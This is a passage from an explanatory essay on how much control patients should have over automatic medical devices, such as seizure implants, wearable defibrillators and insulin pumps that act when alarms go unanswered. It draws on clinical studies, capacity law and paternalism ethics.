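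Gilbert and colleagues think the constant warnings clashed with the patient's picture of herself as someone without epilepsy. They suggest that doctors may be justified in not offering such implants to people who already struggle with their self-image in relation to their illness, at least until more is known. One patient is weak evidence for that policy, which would take the choice away from people who might do well. The light may also have been part of the problem, since a warning that is on for much of the day is little use. Making the device less sensitive, or letting her silence it, would be less drastic than refusing the implant.

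The six interviews show that warnings don't always empower patients or always oppress them, but six are too few to show how common each reaction is. If the six had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 96% for the share of patients who gain a sense of control, and from under 1% to 64% for the share who react like Patient 3. A reaction that affects one patient in ten would be missing from more than half of random samples of six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

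The six had volunteered for experimental brain surgery and then for an interview, so they weren't a random sample, either. People who agree to both may be unusually hopeful about technology. There was no comparison group, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of surgery or the attention of a research team. Cook and O'Brien, who wrote the article with two others, had also run the trial. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't generalise and that patients may not notice changes in themselves, and they recommend interviewing close relatives as well.

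Even so, the interviews show differences between patients that the trial's questionnaires could not. The questionnaires found no significant change on average, but an average can stay level when one patient becomes depressed and another sleeps better than she has in years. A manufacturer who saw only the average might conclude that the warnings had no emotional effect.

### People whose device acts without asking

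The best evidence on automatic treatment comes from users of the RNS System. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021) describes a two-year study at a single medical centre, in which a team led by Tobias Haeusermann observed clinic visits and interviewed 12 patients and their carers. Participants generally did not attribute changes in personality or self-perception to the implant or its stimulation. Patients and relatives did think epilepsy and its drugs had profoundly affected patients' personalities, so researchers who compare implanted patients with healthy people may blame the device for changes that happened years earlier.

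Including carers addresses one objection to the six interviews, because a relative may notice a change that the patient doesn't. But the headline of the publisher's press release, *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self or personality*, is stronger than a study of 12 people can support. Even if none of them had changed, the true rate among patients could be as high as about 22%. The result is reassuring about large and common effects, but it is little evidence about rare ones.

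It also doesn't show that patients are content to have no say over each pulse. People seldom object to something they can't feel, and researchers don't always check what patients feel. Haag and colleagues found studies in which patients did not notice their closed-loop device and others in which they could tell whether it was on. One research team acknowledged collecting no data on whether patients were aware of the stimulation.

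Asking the patient to approve each pulse may make little sense for this device. According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, doctors now generally set it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures as well, so that it stimulates frequently and changes the brain's networks over the long term. A patient who had to approve every pulse would get frequent requests, most of them unrelated to an impending seizure. Her meaningful choices are whether to have the treatment, how strong it should be, and when to suspend it.

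Patients do care about being able to stop treatment. In *Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy*, Haeusermann, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people with the RNS System and seven who had had brain tissue removed. Some of them probably took part in the earlier study too, since the two overlap in time and method. The RNS patients stressed that surgeons were putting something in and could take it out again, and one said that if they did, "nothing would truly change". This comes close to Gilbert's condition that patients can disengage the device. But Haeusermann and colleagues warn that thinking of the operation as reversible may lead patients to underestimate its risks, which include bleeding and infection.

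Some patients also decline treatment for reasons an engineer might not expect. Haag and colleagues describe a patient with a tremor who chose to leave a stimulator off because of the operations needed to replace its battery. A controller programmed only to reduce tremor would have acted against this patient's priorities.

None of this evidence applies easily to implants that treat mood. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a hypothetical case in which a woman's depression implant sends a pulse that dampens her grief at a friend's funeral. She might well object to that pulse, even if she would never notice one that prevented a seizure.

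### When the recording contradicts the patient

An implant that treats automatically also records data, and several of the difficulties doctors report concern the data more than the treatment. UCSF Decision Lab's *New ethical concerns in responsive neurostimulation* (2020) describes a seminar at which two epilepsy specialists, Vikram Rao and Manu Hegde, presented cases from their clinics. *New Ethical and Clinical Challenges in "Closed-Loop" Neuromodulation* (2021) groups cases from one centre into four themes: mismatches between recordings and symptoms, patients' worries about what the device can do, new opportunities and burdens for clinicians, and questions about who owns and can see the data.

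When a patient's reports don't match the device's recordings, both doctor and patient can be unsure what to treat. *A Dilemma* (Nguyen, Ivanisevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a 37-year-old man who took three epilepsy drugs and had received an RNS implant in 2020. He reported no seizures since 2019, but his implant and a hospital recording both showed seizure activity, and the implant recorded more of it. More treatment might reduce that activity without improving anything he could feel, while less might suit him better but would mean disregarding activity that could matter. A warning device that reacted to every such event would interrupt him for episodes he didn't notice.

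Such disagreements are common. In *Modulating limbic circuits in temporal lobe epilepsy*, participants with a different brain stimulator logged their seizures on a mobile app. Across the group, logged seizures accounted for only about 10% of the variation in recorded seizures (R² = 0.1). Some reported seizures had no matching brain activity, and many recorded seizures went unreported. The closest match (R² = 0.62) came from a woman who couldn't remember one type of seizure she had, but whose spouse could often help.

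Participants in Haeusermann's study valued the recordings, which gave them and their clinicians a shared vocabulary for talking about the illness. But when the device didn't confirm a patient's experience, the patient and the people around her could begin to doubt her account. Haeusermann warns that a record that looks objective may seem to discredit what a patient says. A doctor may also be tempted to believe the recording over the patient. Such doubt affects who decides even when nobody overrides anything, because a patient who has learned to distrust her own reports is less likely to ask for a change in her settings.

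Patients can also be frustrated when they cannot see what their device records. One RNS patient told Haeusermann and colleagues about going through brain surgery and then being unable to "see anything about the impact", because the doctor could share the data only at appointments every three months. The recordings can also change treatment. For two participants in the same study, stimulation did not reduce seizures enough, but the recordings showed a single source that surgeons could then remove.

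### What researchers have and haven't asked

Trials of closed-loop devices could have produced better evidence about patients' preferences, but few researchers have tried to collect it. Only one of the 66 studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed included a dedicated ethical assessment, and the rest mostly covered matters such as ethics committee approval. Most of the 66 reported obtaining consent, but only five also looked at how patients reached their decision, including what they needed to know. None explicitly discussed patients' self-determination or evaluated effects on identity.

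Of the 66 studies, 41 included reports from patients or families, often about side effects or how many seizures the patient had. Fifteen studies assessed quality of life after treatment and nine before it. Every study that used a quality-of-life scale reported significant improvement, but a patient's life can improve with a device even if she dislikes how it treats her, so these results don't show whether patients wanted more warnings or fewer.

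The review covers only what researchers published. One team reported discussing the device and its alternatives for ten months before surgery, and other teams may have done something similar without reporting it. The 66 studies also represent fewer than 66 separate groups of patients. Three appear to describe the same 256 people with epilepsy, since they list the same numbers of men and women and the same average age.

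Most interview research has been on illnesses other than epilepsy. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies, of which 19 involved people with Parkinson's disease and only two included people with epilepsy. One of those two was the set of six interviews, and the other covered 16 people with various conditions who were leaving trials of brain devices. The review omits Haeusermann's research, so the evidence is slightly better than this count implies, but none of the 36 studies followed patients for more than a year.

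Across those conditions, people wanted different amounts of control. Many users said their device gave them more independence. Others had become more dependent on technology and medical support, and some preferred this because they trusted health professionals to keep the device working safely. Preferences may also shift with experience. Starke and colleagues list a study by Merner and others of 52 people with Parkinson's disease and how the control they wanted over their stimulators changed during treatment.

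Surveys could show how common each preference is, but there is little research on what people with epilepsy want from warnings and automatic treatment. In *Factors Mediating Public Perceptions of Therapeutic Closed-Loop Brain Implants*, Dada, Chen and colleagues set out to study groups that current treatments serve poorly, partly because the people who build and debate these devices don't represent US society. That is a good reason to survey the public, but people who have never had a seizure can only guess what they would want from a seizure implant.

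A useful survey would also have to describe the device honestly. Researchers should ask people whether they would want a warning device with NeuroVista's record of false alarms and missed seizures, both before they receive a device and after they have lived with it. This would be more informative than asking about a warning that is always right, which most people would presumably welcome.

### Designing for people who want different things

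Patient 3 and Patient 6 reacted in opposite ways to the same kind of device, so a manufacturer that offers only one mode will probably serve some of its users badly. Where the technology allows it, a sensible default is to let patients choose whether the device warns them, asks them or works silently. This choice can't do much for someone like Patient 3 if the device only gives warnings, because switching them off would leave her with an implant that does nothing for her. The device would also have to treat her to offer a mode like Maya's.

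Before surgery, patients can only partly predict which mode they will want. Patient 3 had volunteered for the implant, so asking her in advance what she wanted would not have been enough. Patients need to be able to change modes later without another operation. A clinic could let them try each mode for a few weeks before choosing. It should then ask again at intervals, since patients may tire of warnings they wanted at first or become curious about warnings they had declined.

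Access to the record can be a separate setting. A patient might want to be treated silently during the day and read a summary in the evening, which would inform her without delaying any pulse. Another might find the summary as oppressive as Patient 3 found the red light. Whoever explains the recordings should tell patients that a difference between a recording and their experience doesn't prove either one wrong.

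Even when patients can choose between modes, someone has to decide which modes to offer. Patient 6 would probably have welcomed a light that showed when it was safe to bathe, but her confidence isn't evidence that anyone could make one accurate enough. Designers still need to calculate the harm from missed and needless treatment, and they can refuse to offer a mode that is dangerous for nearly everyone. If four patients in six like to be warned, that may be a reason to make warnings the default, but it doesn't justify imposing them on the other two.

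A patient's choice of mode also doesn't cover every situation. If she wants to approve treatment before the device delivers it, someone still has to decide what the device should do when she doesn't respond to the prompt.

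## Who decides when the patient cannot answer in time

A seizure implant that requires the patient's approval before each pulse will sometimes get no answer, because she may be asleep, away from her phone or already having the seizure.

Richter's rule lets the device decide in an emergency and the patient decide when she has the time and understanding. It leaves open what should happen when she has an hour but is too confused to decide, or when she has only seconds but told her doctor months ago what she wants.

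### What a device may choose

Richter takes his distinction between means, goals and principles from the philosopher Christoph Hubig and uses it to decide how much responsibility people can hand over.

| Level | The choice | Example | What can pass to a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | The means to a fixed objective | Driver assistance in a car | Almost all responsibility, within limits |
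| Strategic | Objectives within a general framework of goals | A self-driving car that takes a detour to avoid traffic | Part of it, if people can intervene and stop the process |
| Moral | Which principles to accept as one's own reasons | A person deciding what she owes to others | None |

He classes releasing medicine when an implant detects a seizure as an operational-level task, and would delegate it to a reliable device that has passed safety tests. More generally, he accepts delegation at the first two levels if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. He objects when a device changes or ranks goals in ways the patient can't understand, challenge or interrupt.

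The levels usefully limit his emergency rule. Strategic delegation requires that someone can interrupt the device, and in an emergency that may be impossible. A device that acts too fast to be stopped should therefore choose only how to reach a goal the patient has already accepted. If its pulses make her drowsy, she and her doctor should decide beforehand how much drowsiness is acceptable to prevent a seizure.

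A technical setting can involve a choice between goals. *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators* (Ringquist, Bianco and Tung, 2026) compares the two wearable defibrillators sold in the United States. By default, one treats fast rhythms from 150 beats a minute and the other from 170. The lower threshold catches more dangerous rhythms but risks more needless shocks, so the patient has a stake in the setting.

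The effect of an unanswered prompt depends on how the designers have divided control between the patient and the device. Her silence blocks the treatment if the device needs her permission, allows it if she has only a veto, and changes nothing if she has neither.

### A shock unless the wearer objects

The wearable defibrillator is the clearest example of a device that tests whether a person can answer. It is a vest with electrodes for people at risk of cardiac arrest who can't have an implanted defibrillator or don't want one. The US company ZOLL sells it as the LifeVest. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2001) for the original model and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) for three later ones, it works as follows:

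1. Electrodes on the chest record the heartbeat, and the device usually needs 15 to 25 seconds to identify a dangerous rhythm.
2. The device vibrates against the skin, sounds an alarm and tells the wearer to press two buttons.
3. If she holds both buttons, the alarms stop and she gets no shock.
4. If she lets go or never presses, the alarms continue and a voice warns bystanders that a shock is coming.
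5. The device delivers the shock, and up to four more if the rhythm continues.

A wearer who faints while holding the buttons lets go of them, and the device treats this release as a sign of danger, according to the FDA's public summary, *LIFECOR Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD®) 2000 System*. ZOLL calls the procedure a "consciousness test" in its *lifevest ems poster*. The time allowed depends on the heart rhythm. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* gives typical response times of 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia and 25 seconds for ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood.

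The buttons protect the wearer from pain and from the risk that a shock to a normally beating heart will cause a dangerous rhythm. There is a small chance that the device won't detect that rhythm.

ZOLL's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator Model 5100 Patient Manual* (2022), which covers a newer model, tells the wearer to press and release the buttons rather than hold them. Holding a button shows that someone is still gripping it, but a single press shows only that she could respond at that moment, so the manual tells her to press again at every new vibration or siren. It also warns relatives never to press for her, because the device would treat their press as hers and might withhold a shock she needs.

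The test works only for people who would normally answer. The FDA's public summary says people shouldn't use the original device if poor sight or hearing could keep them from noticing its messages, or if they take medication that would interfere with pressing the buttons. If such a person didn't respond, that would be poor evidence that she had collapsed.

### How often wearers fail to answer

Before the first model reached patients, its maker tested the buttons on 80 people without heart disease. For a combined 275 days, they wore a version that couldn't give shocks and received alarms at random times. They failed to answer 15 of 2,562 alarms, all while asleep. The device also made one sustained false detection.

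From these results, the maker predicted one needless shock in about 128 years of wear. One false detection every 275 days, with one in 170 going unanswered, gives the same figure, 46,750 days. But the FDA reports that in the trial that followed, six of 289 patients received needless shocks, at a rate of about one every 12 years. The later FDA summary gives a similar rate for adults, 0.00024 a day, or one in about 11 years.

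The multiplication is valid only if false detections and missed alarms are independent. They may not be, because a motorcycle or lawnmower can shake the electrodes enough to imitate a dangerous rhythm and also make the alarm hard to hear, as ZOLL's manual describes. The patients were also ill and wore the device for much longer than the four days allowed in the test. Designers should measure how often people miss an alarm under the conditions that produce false alarms.

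The best trial of the device is VEST, which Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) report in *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people with a weakened heart after a heart attack to drug treatment, either alone or with the vest. Over about three months, 20 of the 1,524 people in the vest group received an appropriate shock and nine received an inappropriate one. Almost a third of the people shocked didn't need it, although they made up only 0.6% of the vest group.

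The devices gave 57,451 alarms for possible arrhythmias, nearly 2,000 for each person shocked, and half of the alarms lasted seven seconds or less. Sixty-nine people stopped a shock by pressing the buttons. Some may have had a real arrhythmia while awake, so not all 69 shocks would necessarily have been mistakes, but without the buttons there would almost certainly have been more needless shocks.

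Three of the 69 received appropriate shocks within a few minutes of pressing and died. A fourth died 12 hours after an appropriate shock. An earlier shock might have saved some of them, but other participants died after shocks that had at first restored a normal rhythm.

VEST didn't show that the vest prevents deaths from arrhythmia. Such deaths occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Many participants weren't wearing the vest when they needed it. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 had it on. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a recent reappraisal, describes later registries as more reassuring about needless shocks, which were relatively few.

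### Awake, in danger and silent

A person can have a dangerous rhythm without fainting. Ringquist, Bianco and Tung (the first two work for ZOLL) examined 676 people who received an appropriate LifeVest shock for ventricular tachycardia in 2021 and 2022. Only 30% of those whose rhythm began at 150 to 170 beats a minute lost consciousness, compared with 50% of those whose rhythm began faster. In the slower group, 36% had used the buttons, compared with 24% in the faster group.

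No loss of consciousness was recorded for 359 people, but only 175 used the buttons. Even if every button user stayed conscious, at least 184 of the 676 (27%) were apparently awake and didn't press. Some may have been too weak or frightened, and others may have wanted the shock. The records came from patients, families and doctors, so some faints may be missing. Even so, the device often correctly shocked people who hadn't fainted.

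The typical episode also lasted about 50 seconds longer when the person had pressed the buttons, in both the slower and the faster group. A patient who feels well enough to press them may still need treatment, so pressing should only delay the shock. The LifeVest continues to monitor her after she presses.

### The implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator has no such buttons, so the patient can't stop a particular shock. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* describes being shocked while conscious as often painful and traumatising.

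Designers of implanted devices try to prevent needless shocks in other ways. The wearable device senses the heart's rhythm through electrodes on the skin, which are more prone to electrical noise. An implanted device can also end some fast rhythms by pacing the heart before delivering a shock. Ringquist and colleagues report that for patients who haven't yet had a dangerous arrhythmia, doctors typically set the implant to treat rhythms of 170 beats a minute or faster, a threshold chosen to limit needless treatment. In the studies they cite, pacing successfully treated slower arrhythmias, which generally didn't cause fainting.

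This is a reasonable substitute for a veto when the rhythm is so fast that the patient is about to collapse. It is a weaker substitute at slower rhythms, when she may be awake and able to answer, and the gentler first treatment matters most in those cases. Adding buttons would give her more control but also expose her to the risk that people in VEST took when they pressed theirs.

### Insulin pumps that stop when nobody answers

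Some insulin pumps also act on a missed alarm, but by withholding treatment. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, an early commercial example, combined a pump with a glucose sensor. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that when the sensor detected low glucose and the user didn't acknowledge the alarm, the pump stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours. Low readings that last two to four hours may lead to seizures, and people with type 1 diabetes have weaker defences against low glucose at night.

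Reviewers describe the trigger differently. One says the user has not "acknowledged" the alarm. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* refers to users who "do not recognize" the warning sounds, and *Severe Hypoglycemia* to users who "ignore" them. A person who ignores an alarm may have chosen to, unlike one who doesn't recognise it. The pump receives the same signal from both, and from someone who is unconscious.

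Stopping insulin is safer than most automatic treatments because a mistaken stop withholds only a limited amount. If a sensor wrongly reports low glucose and the pump would have delivered one unit an hour, the user misses at most two units before delivery resumes. Her glucose may rise, and a long enough interruption could cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. However, studies have found only mild rises after a pause, and *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes ketoacidosis as infrequent. The review also reports fewer moderate and severe episodes of low glucose, particularly in people who have trouble sensing when their glucose is low.

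The randomised evidence supports this exchange. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* concludes that Medtronic's suspension algorithm reduced low glucose but slightly increased high glucose. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies, ten of them randomised, of pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low or predicted to be low. The studies included 1,130 people. Device makers funded five of the studies and gave equipment or other help to three more, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the benefit.

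Later pumps stop insulin without waiting for the user to miss an alarm. The MiniMed 640G does so when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the user's low limit and the algorithm predicts that it will be only 20 mg/dL above that limit in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60, the pump would stop insulin at a reading of 120 if it predicted 80 in half an hour. The user can intervene; otherwise, delivery resumes within two hours at the programmed rate.

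The older pump stopped insulin if the patient did not respond. The newer one stops it without waiting for a response, then restarts it if the patient does not respond. It prevents more low glucose because it acts earlier, but the prediction it acts on may be wrong. The automatic restart protects a sleeping patient from a long pause in insulin that she did not choose.

### How much an unanswered alarm proves

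Sleeping through an alarm isn't consent in the ordinary sense, because a sleeping patient hasn't understood or agreed to anything. Designers sometimes treat it as permission anyway. If the patient consented, she did so earlier, when she accepted a device that would shock her unless she responded. That consent counts only if someone explained what would happen if she didn't respond.

An unanswered alarm can still be evidence that something is wrong. How strong it is depends on how often people miss alarms when nothing is wrong:

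odds of an emergency after no answer = odds before × (chance of no answer in an emergency ÷ chance of no answer in a false alarm)

Suppose one alarm in 100 is for a real emergency and nobody in a real emergency answers. The table uses results from the LifeVest button test and Buckingham and colleagues' finding that children and teenagers slept through 71% of individual glucose alarms.

| Person who receives the alarm | False alarms missed | Chance of an emergency after no answer |
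|---|---|---|
| Average in the button test | 1 in 170 | 63% |
| Asleep in the button test, if a third of alarms came during sleep | 1 in 57 | 37% |
| Away from her phone half the time | 1 in 2 | 2% |
| Child asleep with an early glucose sensor | 71 in 100 | 1.4% |

When a patient doesn't answer the LifeVest defibrillator's loud siren and vibration, the estimated chance of an emergency rises from 1% to more than a third, even at night. The estimate barely changes when a sleeping child doesn't respond to the glucose sensor. A seizure app that sends a message to a phone would be more like the glucose sensor, because users would often miss messages for ordinary reasons. Its makers therefore couldn't cite the LifeVest to justify automatic treatment.

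The insulin pump is still a sensible design despite these figures. Low glucose is common enough among people who use insulin that far more than one alarm in 100 is correct, and a needless pause does little harm. The pump can therefore act on evidence too weak to justify a painful shock from another device.

### Choosing what happens by default

Urgency is the best reason to let a device act when nobody answers. A person in ventricular fibrillation can't answer and will die without treatment, so a defibrillator that waited for permission would fail when she needed it. A seizure implant that waited could fail in the same way if the seizure were seconds away. When a warning comes an hour early, the device can prompt the patient again or alert a carer, so one missed message shouldn't decide whether it acts.

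The harm of a mistake matters as much. If a patient doesn't answer a request to release a long-lasting sedating drug, the device should normally wait, because she can still take the dose later, whereas a dose can't be removed once it's released.

Reversibility is a good guide when the device has time, but it can't decide every case, because a shock and a death from cardiac arrest are both irreversible. It is better to compare the worst likely result of acting with the worst likely result of waiting. When a defibrillator detects a probable cardiac arrest, that comparison favours acting.

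The decision is harder for devices that treat mood. Richter would have a depression implant ask a woman before delivering stimulation that might dampen her grief at a funeral, because it can't detect the occasion, though he admits that asking several times a day seems impractical. Withholding stimulation when she doesn't answer would protect her grief, but it could also leave her untreated when she is too depressed to respond. Since low mood rarely requires treatment within seconds, a call from her clinic after several unanswered requests would be better than stimulation she hasn't agreed to.

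RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory specialists, says a person can also make a fast device less safe by intervening without knowing its state. Its example is a robot for eye surgery, which it suggests people supervise through continuous oversight and later reviews of patients' results. This is a good argument against asking someone to approve movements she can't judge. It doesn't apply to a wearer who knows she is awake, which is the most important fact she can give the defibrillator.

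### When the answer misleads

A device that acts unless the patient stops it fails most obviously when the patient sleeps through the alarm. The FDA describes three inappropriate LifeVest shocks in young patients, two of which happened because electrical noise resembled an arrhythmia and the patient didn't press the buttons. A louder alarm or stronger vibration might wake a sleeping patient, but it would also disturb her during the many alarms that stop by themselves.

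The device may also fail to register a patient's answer. An FDA recall notice describes LifeVest buttons that could work intermittently, which might have prevented a conscious patient from delaying a shock. If her press did not register, the device would have treated her as unconscious.

A patient whose heart is pumping too little blood to the brain may be confused. She may remember that the LifeVest's siren means "press" and do so without understanding that she is refusing a shock. Her press shows that she can respond to a signal, but not that she knows her heart is in danger, so a designer shouldn't treat it as an informed refusal.

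This weakness is clearest in seizures. In some seizures, a person stays upright with her eyes open and makes automatic movements, such as fumbling with whatever is in her hands, but doesn't understand what is happening. She might tap "stop" on her phone by accident. In a seizure that stiffens the muscles, her hand could keep a button pressed long after she lost awareness. Waiting for the patient to let go of a button works if she faints, but a seizure implant that used the same test could withhold treatment throughout the seizure.

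A test of understanding, such as asking her to choose a named colour, would be harder to pass by accident, but it would take longer, and some alert people would fail it under pressure. Patients can give instructions in advance for situations that leave no time for a better test. Richter suggests something similar for patients who can no longer decide, such as those in an untreatable manic state. A woman who knows that she fumbles during seizures could ask her doctor to set the implant to ignore any press made during one. At other times, her press would still stop the device.

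## When a patient's refusal may be overruled

A woman who asks her doctor to make her implant ignore button presses during a seizure is choosing in advance to have some of her refusals overruled. At other times, her refusal should stop the device, because an adult with decision-making capacity may refuse treatment, or stop it once it has begun, even when the choice is unwise.

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) starts from the law of England and Wales, where the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people over 16 can decide about their own treatment. An unwise decision does not by itself overturn that presumption, and the paper adds that having a brain stimulator doesn't either. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) similarly holds that, when brain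 stimulation is used in psychiatry, a doctor must follow a competent patient's wishes even against the doctor's own advice, both when the patient first considers a stimulator and when problems arise later.

Leentjens and colleagues also point out that a patient who takes tablets can cut down or stop at any time, while a patient with a brain stimulator largely depends on a doctor to change its settings. A doctor who disagrees with her can therefore override her by being slow to act.

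### Switching off a defibrillator

Professional guidance on refusing an implanted device is most developed for defibrillators, which can give painful shocks to someone who is already dying of another illness. Dudzinski and colleagues discuss a hospice patient who wanted a defibrillator switched off. Most implanted defibrillators also work as pacemakers, according to Resuscitation Council UK's *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020), so the doctor has to find out which function the patient is refusing. A patient may want no more shocks but still want the pacing that keeps the heart from beating too slowly.

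The *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues) addresses patients who are nearing the end of life "or requesting withdrawal of therapy", so it isn't only for the dying. Six other organisations, from cardiology, geriatrics and palliative care, collaborated on it. The *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* concentrates on irreversible or terminal illness.

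West Midlands Palliative Care's *ICD management* says that patients should ideally decide whether to have the device deactivated while they still have capacity. HMP Global Learning Network reports that experts want the conversation to begin before surgeons implant the device, and that in 2017 US heart societies gave their strongest grade of recommendation to telling patients about deactivation.

Many patients never have that conversation. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* describes 39 patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation. Only 12 had their defibrillators deactivated after the order. The other 27 had devices that could still deliver shocks, and for 23 of them the records showed no discussion of deactivation. In Western studies, between 49% and 100% of patients with such orders had the shocks switched off.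 The problem may grow as people live longer with defibrillators, because the teams who care for them near the end of life often know little about the devices, as the British Heart Rhythm Society notes in *The discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock therapies*.

Pacemaker patients are also poorly informed. The German survey *Patients’ Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy* found that 56% of patients wanted to decide for themselves whether doctors deactivated the pacemaker, and 59% wanted it turned off when they were dying. Only 11% remembered hearing that deactivation was possible. Nobody had overruled these patients, but patients who don't know they may refuse a treatment can't easily exercise that right.

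*Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, another German survey, found cardiologists more willing to switch off a pacemaker in principle than in particular cases. A few would have refused because they had seen a patient suffer after a similar deactivation. That experience is a good reason to plan symptom relief beforehand, but it doesn't justify continuing a treatment that a competent patient has refused. A cardiologist who feels unable to stop it can ask a colleague to take over.

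Stopping a brain stimulator can be dangerous too. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications on removing neural devices, describes a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died in intensive care after removal. A patient needs to know about this risk before she decides, and her doctors may persuade her to stop in a safer way. If she understands the danger and still refuses the stimulation, the danger alone doesn't give them authority to continue it.

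### When judgment is impaired

Doctors may overrule a refusal if the patient is unable to make the decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act, as Meier and D'Sa describe it, an assessor asks whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her decision. If she can't do one or more of these, she lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment of her mind or brain. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to decide whether to pause a stimulator for an hour but unable to decide whether to have it removed.

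The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes with a dangerous choice only to find out whether it is sufficiently voluntary, or to stop it if it isn't, perhaps because the person is confused or misinformed. A hard paternalist would also overrule a free and informed choice for the person's own good. In an example from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A soft paternalist would hold him back, tell him about the danger, and let him cross if he still wanted to.

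A stimulator would be softly paternalistic if it checked that its user knew she would be unprotected overnight, then switched off when she confirmed. Staying on anyway because seizures are dangerous would be hard paternalism. The capacity test is a form of soft paternalism, as long as assessors don't treat a choice they dislike as proof that the patient isn't thinking clearly. Isaiah Berlin warned that people can justify almost any interference by claiming to act for someone's "true" self, and *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* applies his argument to brain devices. A doctor who tells a patient that her true self would want the stimulator on is no longer assessing her ability to decide.

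Vellinga and Ederveen (2004), in *Wilsbekwaamheid*, found a related mistake in two assessments of a 35-year-old man with diabetes, who had dementia after a coma caused by low blood sugar. The assessors had confused his ability to decide with the seriousness of the consequences for him. High stakes are a reason to test capacity more carefully, but they aren't evidence that the person lacks it. A designer would make the same mistake by programming a device to ignore refusals whenever a missed treatment could do great harm.

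Even doctors have trouble applying the test. Patrick Cras, an Antwerp neurologist, says there are few objective criteria for establishing capacity (Demuynck, 2026, *Hoe bepaal je of iemand wilsbekwaam is?*). A device could test whether a patient can retain information and communicate by showing her a fact about her treatment, asking her for it a minute later and recording her decision. But it couldn't judge whether she had weighed the fact against everything else that matters to her.

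A seizure implant measures abnormal brain activity well. That activity might explain why a patient can't make decisions, but its presence doesn't show that she can't. Nguyen and colleagues describe a man whose recordings showed seizure activity although he reported no seizures, and nothing suggests that he couldn't have made decisions during that activity.

A device that used brain activity or slow reactions as a proxy for incapacity would overrule many competent people. Suppose that 1% of refusals come from patients who lack capacity, and that the proxy correctly classifies 95% of patients with capacity and 95% of those without. Out of 1,000 refusals, it would reject about 59, about 50 of them from patients with capacity. The proxy does much better during a seizure that the device has already detected. If half of the refusals during such seizures come from patients without capacity, so will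 about 95% of the refusals it rejects. A crude test may therefore be acceptable for the minute or two that a seizure lasts, if the patient has agreed to it, but not for the rest of the day.

### When the device changes the patient's judgment

Some devices affect the judgment a patient would use to refuse them. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes the best-known case, a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had a deep brain stimulator, which sends current through electrodes in the brain. Three years after the operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated sense of his importance and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help.

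His doctors adjusted the stimulation, and his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and take care of himself. The doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they followed the choice he made in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward and went there under a legal commitment.

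In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon finds the case paradoxical because the man's autonomous choice of a treatment would take away his capacity to make later choices about it. In *Authenticity or autonomy?*, Kraemer (2013) sees a conflict between autonomy, which she equates with mental competence, and authenticity, or being true to oneself. She suggests that the man may have felt like himself with the stimulation on and alienated with it off. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply in the same journal, disputes her view that autonomy and authenticity are separate principles that can conflict.

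Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative because she has no testimony from the man about what felt authentic to him. The criticism is fair, and a simpler explanation is that he didn't want to spend the rest of his life in bed. Glannon's paradox doesn't depend on the man's motive, but it isn't unique to brain implants. A dying patient who accepts deep sedation also makes an autonomous choice that ends her ability to make others.

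The man's later refusals raise a harder problem. If he became manic on the ward and demanded to go home, his doctors could point to the choice he made when he was competent. But if he asked them to turn off the stimulation, doing so would restore his capacity to decide. They should be willing to turn it off, at least for long enough to ask him again.

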